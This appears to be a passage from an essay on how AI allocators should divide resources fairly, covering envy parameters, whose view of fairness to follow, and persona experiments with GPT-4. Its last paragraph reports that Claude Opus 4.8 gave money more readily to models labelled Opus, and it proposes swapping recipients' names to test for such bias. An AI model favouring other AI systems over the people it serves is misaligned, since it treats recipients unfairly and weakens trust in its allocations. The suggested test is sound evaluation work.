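When an allocator has 100 units to share between two recipients, every split that uses them all is worth −50α to it, whether the recipients get 50 each or one gets everything. An allocator with any envy would do best by throwing all 100 away. Its α therefore can't be used to work out how to treat the recipients fairly. Fair treatment depends on how much weight the allocator gives to the total, to the person with least, and to differences in need or effort.

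One argument for making these weights resemble people's is that recipients have to live with the result and are more likely to accept a division that matches their own sense of fairness. But people disagree about what is fair. In one survey, 82 per cent of people said it was unfair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels from 15 to 20 dollars after a storm. When Horton and colleagues gave GPT-4 political personas, the socialist and left-wing ones always objected, while the conservative and libertarian ones were more accepting. These results illustrate that someone has to decide whose view of fairness the model should follow, though they are not evidence of how real voters differ.

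People also have habits that an allocator shouldn't copy, such as favouring their own group. Claude Opus 4.8 similarly gave money more readily to models labelled Opus. A better test of an allocator than measuring its envy would be to swap the recipients' names and check whether the division changes.
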